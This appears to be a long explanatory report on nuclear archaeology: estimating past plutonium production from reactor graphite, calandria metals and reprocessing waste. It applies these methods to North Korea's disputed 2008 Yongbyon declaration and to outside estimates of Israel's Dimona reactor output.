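This is an impressive result, but the agreement was closer than the method's stated error would lead one to expect. An estimate with a standard error of 5.2 per cent falls within 0.3 per cent of the true value only about one time in twenty. Either the team had some luck or its stated error was too cautious, and one test is not enough to tell which. The 5.2 per cent is a fairer measure of the method's accuracy. For this reactor it amounts to 189 kg, or about 24 significant quantities.

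The operator's figure was also uncertain. It rested on records of fuel reprocessing, and Reid and colleagues say only that the two totals agreed within the uncertainty. In 1993 a minister told the British Parliament that estimates of the plutonium created at Trawsfynydd before 1986–87 could be produced "only at disproportionate cost" (Hansard), so some of the operator's total was probably reconstructed later.

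The test also had a helpful operator. PNNL's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, a later primer, explains that detailed knowledge of a reactor's operating history is not necessary but can reduce the uncertainty. In a real dispute, the state whose declaration is in question would supply that history, so inspectors would have to decide how much of it to believe.

### How precise the method can become

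Wood and colleagues' estimates show that knowing more about a reactor's operating history reduces the error. They estimated an error of 7 per cent for a generic production reactor with about 30 samples, one indicator element and very little information, including a graphite temperature known only to within 400 degrees. With more realistic assumptions about what Russia could tell investigators, the error fell to 2.55 per cent. In their 2014 review, they claim an error of less than 2 per cent for well-characterised graphite reactors. That figure comes from the method's developers, and Trawsfynydd is the only full-scale demonstration in their list of milestones.

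Whether such an error is acceptable depends on the size of the programme. For a reactor that made 50 kg of plutonium in its life, a 5 per cent error is 2.5 kg, less than a third of a significant quantity. At Hanford or in Russia, where reactors made tonnes, the same percentage is enough plutonium for many weapons.

The total for several reactors can have a smaller percentage error than the estimate for a single reactor, if the errors are independent. Wood and colleagues calculated in 2002 that if the estimate for each of Russia's 13 production reactors had an error of 5 per cent, the total would have an error of about 1.4 per cent. They concede that the estimates would not be completely independent, and an error in the nuclear data or the computer model would affect all 13. If the reactors shared the whole 5 per cent error, the total would also have an error of 5 per cent, or about 6 tonnes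 of the 125 tonnes that the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov estimated Russia had produced.

Plutonium losses after the fuel leaves the reactor put a limit on all of this. The graphite gives the plutonium made in the reactor, but a declaration concerns the plutonium that the state separated. At Hanford the reprocessing plants recovered roughly 95 to 99 per cent, depending on the process and the batch, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 to 2 per cent that is very hard to reduce. The two errors combine as follows:

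total error = √(graphite error² + reprocessing error²)

If the reprocessing error is 2 per cent, reducing the error in the graphite estimate from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the total error from 5.4 to 2.2 per cent. Even a perfect graphite estimate would leave an error of 2 per cent. The reactor's total also includes plutonium in unreprocessed fuel, which inspectors would have to measure separately.

The estimate also leaves out any reactor that the state has not declared. It shows whether a known reactor could have made more plutonium than the state admits. That is only part of the completeness question, though probably the larger part in a country where a reactor of useful size would be difficult to hide.

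### Replaced parts and damaged graphite

The method assumes that the graphite has been in the reactor since it began operating. Reid and colleagues found no sign that the United States, Britain, France or Russia had replaced significant portions of the graphite in their large production reactors. But in many cases Russian operators did replace the graphite linings of the fuel tubes, which are the easiest part to sample. Some Russian graphite may also be contaminated because cooling water leaked into it or, in a few cases, fuel melted.

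Wood and colleagues call these problems serious but believe investigators can overcome them. Some support comes from Seversk in Siberia, where the Moscow State Engineering Physics Institute sampled the graphite of three reactors between 1996 and 2000 to plan their dismantling. The work also showed that sampling was feasible and gave some assurance that the graphite contained useful elements.

If a state had secretly replaced the graphite, the new blocks would indicate a much shorter operating history than it had declared. That would expose the replacement but not the missing production. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt note that the ratio of samarium-148 to samarium-149, though unsuitable for a long history, would be a good indicator for the short period since the replacement.

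These estimates require the state to let inspectors drill into its reactor core. Gasner and Glaser note that the reactor need not be permanently closed, since inspectors could also take samples during a refuelling shutdown. But the core must not have been dismantled.

### Reactors without graphite

Israel, India and Pakistan have relied more on reactors that slow neutrons with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. These reactors have no graphite to sample, so Gasner and Glaser (2011), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors*, propose sampling the calandria, the tank that holds the heavy water and has tubes running through it for the fuel. The calandria is close to the fuel, and inspectors could sample it at many points.

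Researchers simulated a Canadian reactor, NRX, because India built a copy of it and used the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The calandria in such reactors is usually an aluminium alloy. An old piece of reactor-grade aluminium contained 2 parts per million of boron, 200 of titanium and 5,100 of iron, which is plenty to measure. However, the fluence can be much higher than in a graphite reactor, and the boron-10 disappears quickly. Chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel are more useful, although there are only poor data on how readily some of the chlorine, calcium and nickel isotopes absorb neutrons.

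Gasner and Glaser would sample along a single fuel channel, work out its average fluence, and use a simulation of the core to calculate the reactor's total plutonium production, whereas the Trawsfynydd team fitted one curve to the whole core. In their example, a fluence of 4.0 × 10²² neutrons per square centimetre in one ring of channels corresponds to 264 kg of plutonium over the reactor's life. Each further channel gives another estimate of the same total, and averaging them reduces the error.

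This needs fewer samples, which is an advantage in a radioactive core. But the estimates are only partly independent, although Gasner and Glaser describe them as independent, because they all depend on the same simulation. If the simulation has the wrong distribution of neutrons, additional channels will not necessarily correct the total, though disagreement between them might reveal the problem.

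Their study was a calculation, and they called for a full-scale test. PNNL had meanwhile extended the ratio method to metal parts, with trials at research reactors in Michigan in 2004 and in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 2005 and 2006. Wood and colleagues list a 2012 proof of principle for heavy-water reactors but give no error for it. None of this work was a blind test on a large heavy-water reactor whose plutonium total was known.

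### Plutonium or tritium

Plutonium is harder to estimate in heavy-water reactors, because some of them also made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. Reactors make tritium by exposing lithium to neutrons, and a neutron absorbed by lithium can't also make plutonium. Fetter recognised in 1993 that the fluence is practically the same whether a reactor makes plutonium or tritium, so inspectors could only check whether the declared amounts of the two together are consistent with the fluence.

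This leaves a lot of room for a false declaration. One captured neutron makes either one atom of tritium, with a mass of 3, or one atom of plutonium, with a mass of 239, so making a kilogram of tritium uses as many neutrons as making about 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities. Tritium also has a half-life of 12.3 years, so only about a tenth is left after 40 years. If a state claimed to have made a few kilograms of tritium in the 1970s, inspectors could not expect it to show them.

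In *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser (2018) looked for a way to tell whether a reactor had been making plutonium or tritium. Tritium production uses different fuel and targets from plutonium production, which changes the energies of the neutrons. Some isotopes of hafnium and tungsten absorb neutrons strongly at the energies where the difference is greatest. The ratios of these isotopes should therefore depend on what the reactor was making as well as on the fluence.

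An inspector would first measure a ratio that hardly depends on the product, such as titanium-50 to titanium-49, to establish the fluence. The inspector would then calculate the hafnium or tungsten ratio expected at that fluence if the declaration were true, and compare it with the measured ratio.

The simulations used two fuel designs based on those of the Savannah River Plant, an American site that made both plutonium and tritium. In one case, a state declared 300 days of tritium production but made 626 kg of plutonium instead, and the hafnium ratio was 31 per cent lower than the declaration implied. In the other, a state declared 4,000 days of tritium production but spent 1,200 of them making 2.5 tonnes of plutonium, and the tungsten ratio was 21 per cent lower than the declaration implied.

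These shifts would be easy to measure, but they come from very large deceptions. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the deception, each percentage point of change in the tungsten ratio in the second case corresponds to about 120 kg of plutonium. The smallest detectable amount depends on errors in the model, the reactor's design data and the sample's position. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues did not calculate these errors, though they say that such an analysis is necessary. They also say that inspectors must know exactly where a sample came from, because neutron energies vary across the core.

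A more basic obstacle is that the calandria Gasner and Glaser want to sample is typically made of aluminium, which does not normally contain traces of hafnium and tungsten, though zircaloy, another common reactor metal, does. Sampling an old heavy-water reactor with an aluminium calandria might therefore give a good estimate of the total fluence without showing how much of it was used to make plutonium, unless other parts of the core contain the right elements.

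### Working from reprocessing waste

If the reactor is gone or closed to them, inspectors may still have the waste from the plant that separated the plutonium. This high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue of the dissolved fuel, contains fission products and leftover plutonium. Their isotope ratios depend on the type of reactor, the burn-up of the fuel and the time since it left the reactor. In 1992 the IAEA used such ratios to show that North Korea's declaration was wrong. Researchers are now trying to calculate from the waste what irradiation produced it.

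Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using evidence. The computer tries a possible reactor history, predicts the isotope ratios it would leave, and gives the history more weight the better the prediction fits the evidence. Repeating this many times produces a probability for each value. A full reactor simulation would be too slow to repeat so often, so the group trained a fast statistical model to imitate one.

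In the simpler of the two exercises, each sample came from a single kind of fuel. The method had to identify which of three reactor types, including one modelled on the North Korean reactor, the fuel came from, and estimate the fuel's burn-up, time since irradiation, original enrichment and power density. Across 600 simulated cases, it got the reactor type wrong once and was inconclusive once. In 573 cases, or 95.5 per cent, the true values of all four quantities lay within the ranges the method gave.

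Those ranges were meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, so this success rate shows that they were reliable, but not how narrow they were. Jung and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, the ranges were much narrower than those the method started with, but they don't convert them into an error in kilograms of plutonium. The test was also easy, because the simulated samples came from the same fast models that the method used to interpret them, so any mistake in those models would have cancelled out. The test assumed an uncertainty of 10 per cent for every ratio, which is a simplification because some isotopes are much harder to measure than others.

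The other exercise was closer to real waste, because tanks usually contain residues from many batches. It used mixtures of waste from two batches of fuel from one power reactor, in ten combinations of burn-up and age and 19 proportions. The method usually recovered the histories when both batches had a high burn-up. It also worked when one burn-up was high and the other low, unless the low-burn-up batch was only a small part of the mixture. When both had a low burn-up, it mostly failed, although it established that the burn-up was below 15 megawatt-days per kilogram.

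This failure matters because operators who want weapons plutonium take the fuel out early. In Gasner and Glaser's simulations, weapon-grade plutonium corresponds to a burn-up of about 1.3 megawatt-days per kilogram. The low-burn-up batches in the mixture test had burn-ups of 1.5 and 3, so they most resembled a weapons programme. The test used a model of a power reactor, and a model built for a plutonium production reactor might do better.

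The burn-up gives the amount of plutonium per tonne of fuel, so calculating a plutonium total from the waste also requires knowing how many tonnes the plant processed. Establishing that would require measuring the volume and concentration of all the waste, which assumes that the state has shown inspectors every tank.

In 2026 Jung presented a more developed version, the Bayesian Reprocessing Waste Analysis Method, at a German Physical Society (DPG) meeting in Erlangen. His abstract in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) reports that in simulations it again identified the reactor type and recovered burn-up, cooling time, enrichment and power density. He also took what he calls the first steps towards validation, using measured spent-fuel compositions from the SFCOMPO database. The method correctly reconstructed the operating parameters of a pressurised water reactor and of a Magnox-type reactor,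 the same family as Trawsfynydd. The abstract gives no error figures for the simulations or the measured data.

These measurements came from spent fuel, which is simpler than waste because each sample has one known history and has not been through a reprocessing plant. There is little evidence from waste itself. Figueroa and Göttsche gave a 2021 conference paper whose title includes the phrase "first experimental results" from measurements of reprocessing waste, so some work on real samples seems to have taken place. But in 2024 they and Jung still used simulated samples, citing the absence of actual measurement data from nuclear waste. Nobody appears to have published a test like the one at Trawsfynydd, in which a team estimates a plant's plutonium production from its real waste and the operator then releases its records.

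## North Korea, 2008: the Yongbyon operating records and the disputed plutonium total

The question of how much plutonium North Korea had made came up again in 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2010), North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. In February 2007, at the six-party talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed to shut down and disable its plutonium plants at Yongbyon. It also promised a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear activities, in return for energy aid and relief from some American sanctions. The declaration would go to China, which chaired the talks, and the United States took the lead in checking it.

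### Eighteen thousand pages

North Korea discussed a first version of its declaration with American officials in November 2007. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, objected that it left out known programmes and facilities. According to Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2008*, he told reporters in January 2008 that "a partial declaration is really no declaration at all". The missing subjects were a suspected uranium enrichment programme and suspected help for a reactor in Syria.

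By April, Hill had accepted a compromise. The declaration would cover plutonium, and North Korea would merely "acknowledge" American concerns about the other two subjects in a separate document. Verification could now establish, at most, that the plutonium account was complete.

On 8 May 2008 North Korea gave its operating records to Sung Kim, who headed the State Department's Korea office. Dawn's *N. Korea takes 'important step' to N-disclosure* (2008) reports that he brought back 18,822 pages in 314 volumes. They contained daily logs, production notes and receipts from the reactor and the reprocessing plant dating back to 1986, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*. The set averages about four pages for each day of the reactor's operating periods, so it probably held daily summaries rather than every instrument reading.

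The U.S. Department of State's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) originally gave 1990 as the starting date of the Yongbyon operating records, and the research institute that republished the text corrected it to 1986. Records that began in 1990 would have missed the long shutdown of 1989, when North Korea may have removed fuel to make plutonium that it never declared.

The Washington Times (2008) reported that Kim told reporters the records "appear to be a complete set" on a first assessment. He was judging only whether volumes were missing, as experts had not yet translated the pages. He said the experts would also need to interview North Korean scientists and visit the sites. The United States does not seem to have published the results of the detailed review.

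In June 2008 American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that the pages of the operating records carried traces of HEU. No measurements appear to be public, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Traces would not have proved that North Korea enriched uranium, since equipment bought abroad can arrive contaminated. But uranium enrichment, which the negotiators had set aside, turned out to be important. *2008*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' illustrated account of a visit to Yongbyon that February, shows Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspecting disabled machinery in the fuel fabrication plant. On a later visit he found that the North Koreans had converted the building into a modern centrifuge plant.

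### One declaration, several totals

North Korea submitted its declaration to China on 26 June 2008. The text is not public, and press reports differed on its plutonium figure. The *Washington Post* gave 37 kg, while Global Security Newswire's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium* (2008) gave 30.8 kg.

The two figures may describe the same declaration. Not all the plutonium a reactor makes ends up in weapons, and two sums connect the quantities:

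produced = separated + lost in reprocessing + still in the fuel

separated = weapons and stored metal + used in tests + lost in making metal

The 30.8 kg was separated plutonium. The fuel from the reactor's last run was still unprocessed in 2008, and David Albright thought it held another 6 to 7 kg. The total is then 37 to 38 kg, close to the *Post*'s figure. Global Security Newswire calls this the amount North Korea had produced, but that total leaves out any plutonium lost in the reprocessing waste. If the plant lost 10 per cent, the 30.8 kg came from about 34 kg in the fuel, and total production was nearer 41 kg.

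The earlier figure of about 30 kg caused the same confusion. The Arms Control Association reported it as the amount of plutonium produced, but Albright, Brannan and Shire concluded in *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (2008), based on a conversation with a knowledgeable official, that it was the amount separated.

The American estimates are no easier to compare:

- An unclassified intelligence report to Congress in August 2007 stated that North Korea could have produced up to 50 kg before the 2006 test.
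- The Washington Times gave an official range of 65 to 110 pounds, or about 30 to 50 kg.
- In May 2008 the *Washington Post* reported a new estimate of the stockpile, with a baseline of 35 to 40 kg and a high end of 50 to 60 kg.

Only the first of these clearly refers to production. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin 2011), a later report for Congress, gives a range of 30 to 50 kg, explicitly for separated plutonium.

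Albright and colleagues estimated total plutonium production at 46 to 64 kg and the separated stock at 28 to 50 kg, after subtracting about 5 kg for the 2006 test. North Korea reportedly declared that it had used 2 kg in the test, which leaves 28.8 kg of its declared separated plutonium. That is at the very bottom of their range for the separated stock. The range also allows for an unloading of reactor fuel before 1990, which North Korea denied.

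Albright called the 2 kg of plutonium that North Korea declared for its nuclear test "the most puzzling thing in the entire declaration", because most estimates of the amount needed for a weapon are much higher, though he thought such a small amount possible. The explosion was small enough for some observers to consider it a failure. A state that wanted to hide plutonium would do better to overstate what the test had used. If North Korea had separated 30.8 kg and used 5 kg while declaring only 2 kg, it would have had 25.8 kg left to show inspectors who expected 28.8 kg. If it did understate the amount, perhaps it wanted to appear capable of building very small weapons.

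North Korea also gave different figures for how much plutonium it had turned into weapons. According to the October 2008 report, it had directed everything except the 2 kg in its tested device, or 28.8 kg, towards developing weapons. In January 2009 it told a visiting American, Selig Harrison, that it had "weaponized" almost 31 kg. The two figures are consistent if the second included the tested device.

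### Checking the logs against each other

Reviewers could compare the reactor logs with the reprocessing records because both describe the same fuel at different stages. The heat output in the logs gives the fuel's burn-up, and so the amount of plutonium each tonne should contain. The reprocessing records should show the same amount per tonne in the dissolved fuel. The 2021 estimates discussed below put the plutonium content at about 0.55 kg per tonne for fuel unloaded in 1994 and about 0.26 kg per tonne for fuel unloaded in 2005. If the reprocessing records had given similar values for both batches, one set of records would have been wrong.

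The receipts can be used to count the fuel rods. A full core has about 8,000 rods, each containing 6.24 kg of uranium, for a total of 50 tonnes, and every rod had to be accounted for at the reprocessing plant or in storage. The Americans oversaw the unloading of the last core, and a Los Alamos radiation detector checked every rod that left the reactor, so they did not have to rely on paper records. The IAEA had been able to do much less in 1994.

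These comparisons would catch careless or partial falsification, but they would be less useful against a forger who cut the recorded reactor power by a quarter throughout and reduced the reprocessing figures in proportion, because the two sets of records would still agree. Inspectors in South Africa could at least argue that the record-keepers had no reason to expect an audit. North Korea had been in dispute with the IAEA since 1992 and had fifteen years to prepare for one.

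The State Department expected the records to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns", presumably the small campaign of 1990, the 2003 reprocessing of fuel unloaded in 1994, and the reprocessing of fuel unloaded in 2005. If so, the records repeated North Korea's 1992 account, which the IAEA's samples had already contradicted.

Hecker thought that verification could reach a "high degree of confidence" about North Korea's production if it cooperated. He thought this would require access to the waste, to measure its isotopes, and to the plant's equipment, to measure the plutonium stuck inside it.

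### The dispute over samples

In May, Kim reported that North Korea had agreed to cooperate fully with verification, but the procedures still had to be negotiated. In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in exchange for North Korea's acceptance of verification measures. These included a study of the reactor's graphite, which Albright considered the main reason to support the deal. Experts from the six countries would do the checking, with the IAEA taking part, and Hill expected site visits to begin by the end of the year.

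Global Security Newswire reported on 24 October that North Korea objected to putting the terms for site visits and sampling in writing. In November its foreign ministry announced that the country had agreed only to visits, document checks and interviews with technicians. The six delegations met in Beijing in December but failed to agree on a written protocol.

The three methods that North Korea offered all depended on what it chose to write, say or show. Reviewers could have used them to find contradictions, but not to measure the total independently. North Korea may have had other motives for refusing sampling. Samples can reveal details of weapons work, and it had seen in 1992 how much could be learned from a few wipes. It was also still bargaining over energy aid, and had earlier slowed fuel unloading from 80 rods a day to 30 because deliveries were late.

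In April 2009 the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it would restore the reactor. It later reprocessed the fuel that American experts had watched it unload.

### Rebuilding the total from outside

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimated North Korea's production in 2021 by simulating the reactor with open-source software. They calculate that at 25 megawatts of heat, without interruption, it would make 8.1 kg of plutonium a year. This is about 0.89 grams per megawatt-day, so a rough version of their estimate is:

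plutonium in grams ≈ 0.89 × power in megawatts × share of time running × days

Nobody outside North Korea knows the reactor's power and running time with any precision. The IAEA had no monitoring on site from the end of 2002 until the shutdown in July 2007, and it repeated in *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) that it could draw no conclusions about that period. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt therefore assumed a low case of 20 megawatts for 70 per cent of the time and a high case of 25 megawatts for 80 per cent. For the roughly 760 days from June 2005 to July 2007, the formula gives 9.5 kg of plutonium in the low case and 13.5 kg in the high case. Their simulation gives 12.1 ± 2.0 kg.

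For the core that North Korea unloaded in 1994, they used Albright's published estimate of the burn-up instead. The three runs come to:

| Run | Plutonium produced (kg) |
|---|---|
| 1986 to 1994 | 27.6 ± 1.8 |
| 2003 to April 2005 | 12.8 ± 2.2 |
| June 2005 to July 2007 | 12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Total to 2007 | 52.5 |

This is about 15 kg more than the 37 to 38 kg that the reports of the declaration add up to, or nearly two significant quantities. Breaking the gap down shows where it comes from:

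| | Declaration, as reported (kg) | 2021 reconstruction (kg) | Difference (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated by 2007 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 5.6 |
| Lost in reprocessing | not included | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| In the last core | 6 to 7 (Albright's estimate) | 12.1 | about 5.6 |

The reconstruction's figure for separated plutonium comes from the first two runs and an assumed loss of 10 per cent. About a quarter of the gap is therefore waste that the press reports left out, which is not evidence of whether the declaration was honest. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt assume a further 10 per cent loss when a plant turns plutonium into metal. If the declared 30.8 kg was finished metal, it should be compared with about 33 kg, which it nearly matches.

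The figure for the last core is harder to explain. To make only 6 to 7 kg of plutonium in 760 days, the reactor would have had to average 9 to 10 megawatts, well below the low case of 14. It was old and had stood idle for nearly nine years, so it may have run that poorly. The daily logs should show any long interruptions, and satellite images of steam from the cooling tower could have confirmed them.

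The published margins are somewhat too narrow. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt took the burn-up of the 1994 core to be between 500 and 700 megawatt-days per tonne. For 50 tonnes of fuel, that range spans 10,000 megawatt-days, or about 9 kg of plutonium, so the margin on the first run should be nearer 4 kg than 1.8 kg. With the lowest burn-up and the low case for both later runs, total production would be about 43 kg. The declaration implies about 41 kg once reprocessing losses are added. Outside analysts therefore cannot show that the declared total is false, but it can be true only if nearly every uncertain quantity was at the low end of its range.

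The gap does not come from the 1989 shutdown, because the main estimate is based on North Korea's claim that it removed no significant amount of fuel before 1994. If the operators instead replaced the whole core in 1989, at a burn-up of 185 megawatt-days per tonne, and reprocessed the old fuel, the estimated stock of plutonium metal in 2020 rises from 40.4 to 45.7 kg. Allowing for the two losses, that corresponds to about 6.5 kg of extra production, which would put total production up to 2007 at about 59 kg.

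### What graphite samples could have settled

The graphite study that North Korea accepted in October 2008 and then blocked would have tested these assumptions directly. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt give a formula that converts the average ratio R of boron-11 to boron-10 in the graphite into the reactor's lifetime production:

plutonium in kg ≈ 32.0 × ln R − 45.0

The ratio is about 21 for 52.5 kg and 13 to 15 for 38 to 41 kg, a difference that a laboratory can easily detect. Even with the 5.2 per cent standard error of the Trawsfynydd test, the uncertainty on 52.5 kg would have been less than 3 kg, while the gap between the totals is 12 to 15 kg.

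Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, proposed that inspectors take samples at 200 positions in one quarter of the core, assuming the other three quarters were the same. An expert at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute simulated the boron ratios at those positions. Kang then followed the same steps as the Trawsfynydd team, using a simpler model of a single fuel channel. His estimate was 42.84 kg of plutonium, 1.1 per cent above the full simulation's 42.39 kg.

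Kang calculated the 42 kg of plutonium by treating all the operation up to 2007 as a single load of fuel with a burn-up of 1,100 megawatt-days per tonne. The reactor had used at least three loads, so the figure is not an estimate of what North Korea made. His 1.1 per cent error covers only the simpler model and the curve fitting, not errors in real measurements or in the simulation itself.

The simulated ratios show how uneven neutron exposure would be in this core. Along one channel, boron-10 fell to about 1.3 per cent of its original share near the middle of the core but only to about 20 per cent at the ends, so the ends had received a little over a third as many neutrons as the middle.

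The assumption of symmetry is weaker. The simulation has every control rod withdrawn, but North Korea said in the 1990s that the rods had made the early core lopsided. If that was true, samples from one quarter of the core could mislead inspectors, who would have needed at least some from the other quarters. Those samples would also have tested North Korea's explanation, because a lopsided core should have left different boron in different quarters.

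Graphite samples would have been less helpful in determining what happened to the core in 1989. They could have shown whether the reactor had run enough to make 59 kg of plutonium instead of 52 kg, but replacing the core without running the reactor any harder would have barely changed the boron ratio. Inspectors would still have needed to examine the reprocessing waste to find out whether the operators had reprocessed a core removed that year.

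### Production since 2009

The reactor ran again from August 2013 to October 2015 and from early 2016 to the spring of 2018. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that these runs added 12.1 and 12.8 kg of plutonium, bringing the total to 77 ± 9.9 kg by 2020. They then subtract the losses and 22 kg for four nuclear tests, at 5 or 6 kg each, to reach a stock of 40.4 ± 8.0 kg. Hecker estimated the stock at 36.5 ± 11.5 kg. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the first uses Hecker's assumptions about the tests.

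*IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board on 18 November 2026 that the reactor was probably still running and was in its seventh irradiation cycle. The 2021 reconstruction covers five cycles, so North Korea has apparently completed a sixth since. If the sixth resembled the two before it, it produced about 12 kg of plutonium. A separate light-water reactor at Yongbyon has been operating since April 2026.

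The reactor's later runs also make the 2008 declaration harder to check. The graphite now reflects total production since 1986, so inspectors who sampled it today would have to subtract the production of all the later runs before comparing the result with North Korea's declaration. An error of 2 kg in each of four later runs could hide 8 kg, half the disputed amount, if the errors all went the same way.

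Uranium has also become a large part of the programme. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) describes an IAEA report of 28 August on a new plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades, and on an expanded annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Grossi added in November that an extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant was built in about six weeks. The IAEA works mainly from satellite images and open sources, including North Korean state media photographs. It can use these to count halls and estimate how many centrifuges would fit, but not to determine how much highly enriched uranium the plants have produced.

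## Israel: estimating Dimona's plutonium without inspection

Unlike North Korea, Israel has never given inspectors a declaration that they could check. It has not joined the NPT, so the IAEA has no authority to inspect the reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, where analysts believe Israel makes its weapons plutonium. Bar reports in *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* that, according to the IAEA, Israel need not provide information on any facility except its small research reactor at Soreq. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Outside estimates of its plutonium production depend mainly on a one-day visit by American scientists in 1961, a technician's account from 1986, and satellite images.

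### What Vanunu told the Sunday Times

Mordechai Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985. He spent part of that time in Machon 2, an underground plant that separates plutonium and shapes it into weapon components. He secretly took about 60 photographs there and brought them to London with his notes. Hounam's *Revealed* (1986), the Sunday Times front-page article of 5 October, reported that the plant produced 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Scientists the newspaper consulted calculated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Israeli agents had already abducted Vanunu, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Prime Minister Shimon Peres responded only by repeating the usual formula that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region (JTA, *Peres*, 1986).

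The transcripts of Vanunu's interviews in fact support three different rates. He said that the plant ran around the clock but closed for maintenance from July to October, which leaves 242 days a year. At one point in the process, called Unit 14, the solution of dissolved fuel contained 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium per litre. The yearly output is therefore:

plutonium per year = plutonium per litre × litres per hour × 24 × 242

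- At a flow of 20.9 litres an hour, this gives about 21 kg.
- At 35 litres an hour, which Vanunu also mentioned, it gives about 36 kg.
- Vanunu also counted nine metal "buttons" a week, each of 130 grams, which comes to about 40 kg.

Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, reconcile the two higher figures. If about 10 per cent of the metal became scrap during weapon manufacture and went back into new buttons, 36 kg from the fuel would yield 40 kg of buttons. Such a loss would be normal, though Vanunu did not mention it.

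The two flow rates also seem compatible. Vanunu said Unit 14 ran at 150 to 175 per cent of standard production, and 35 litres is 167 per cent of 20.9 litres. If 20.9 litres was the standard rate, the disagreement is over how much of the year the plant ran above that rate.

### The check from reactor power

Whatever the plant separated, the reactor had to make first. Rearranged, the formula used for Yongbyon gives the power it needed:

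power in megawatts = plutonium in grams / (grams per megawatt-day × days at full power)

At roughly 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, much the same as at Yongbyon, 40 kg in 300 days requires about 148 megawatts of heat. Glaser and Miller use a simulated yield of 0.96 grams, 270 days and 36 kg, and get 139 megawatts. Their yield and running time give these outputs for the powers that analysts have discussed:

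| Reactor power (megawatts of heat) | Source of the figure | Plutonium per year (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Official design power | 6.7 |
| 40 | Cooling loops described in 1961 | 10.4 |
| 70 | Unnamed US officials, for the 1970s | 18.1 |
| 140 | Vanunu's higher flow rate | 36.3 |
| 150 | The Sunday Times | 38.9 |

The official figure was probably too low from the start. In 1961 Dimona's director told the American visitors that the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 megawatts each, enough for about 40 megawatts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a 1980 study for the US Congress that put the reactor's capacity at 9 to 10 kg of fissile plutonium a year, which is also consistent with 40 megawatts. To match the Sunday Times figure, Israel would have had to raise the power to almost six times the official level.

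### Cooling, uranium and a possible backlog

Dimona's reactor generates no electricity, so practically all its heat has to leave through the cooling system. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Plutonium Production* reports that the builders made the cooling circuit three times larger than the stated power required. Three times the stated 26 megawatts is 78, which would allow the reactor to run at 70 megawatts but not at 150.

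Satellite images also make the higher figure of 150 megawatts less likely, though they don't exclude it. The cooling towers look the same in an American reconnaissance photograph from September 1971 and a commercial image from February 2021. Hounam's article claimed that a hidden cooling system disguised the reactor's output. Glaser and Miller accept that Israel could have upgraded the inside of the towers and heat exchangers or installed another system, but nobody outside Israel seems to have identified such a system.

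Uranium consumption provides another check. Vanunu's ratio of plutonium to uranium implies that the fuel produced about 450 megawatt-days per tonne before it left the reactor. At that burn-up, a 40-megawatt reactor uses 24 tonnes of uranium a year, and a 140-megawatt reactor uses 84. Vanunu said that fuel stayed in the core for three months. At three loads a year, using 84 tonnes would require a 28-tonne core, but the original design held about 8.5 tonnes. With the original core, the operators would have had to change the fuel much more often than he reported.

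The uranium supply is less conclusive evidence. The Wisconsin Project describes the diversion of 200 tonnes of Belgian uranium to Israel in 1968, which would have fuelled the reactor for about eight years at 40 megawatts and less than two and a half at 140. But lightly irradiated fuel has lost little of its uranium-235, so Israel could have recovered and reused the uranium.

Those who doubt the 150-megawatt figure often argue that Vanunu saw the plant working through a backlog of old fuel. *Nuclear Weapons and Fissile Material in Israel*, a page on the personal website Johnston's Archive, reports that a review of satellite images by the Federation of American Scientists in 2000 supported this explanation. Glaser and Miller object that a backlog can't fully explain such a high throughput over the eight years Vanunu worked there.

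The arithmetic supports them. If the reactor made 18 kg of plutonium a year and the plant separated 36 kg, the plant would have needed a backlog of 144 kg of unseparated plutonium to do this for eight years. Running at 40 megawatts until 1970 and 70 megawatts afterwards, the reactor would have made only about 180 kg by the end of 1976. Israel would have had to leave four-fifths of that unseparated, although by then the CIA had believed for years that Israel had assembled nuclear devices. It is much more plausible that the backlog was smaller and that the plant worked through it in a few busy years.

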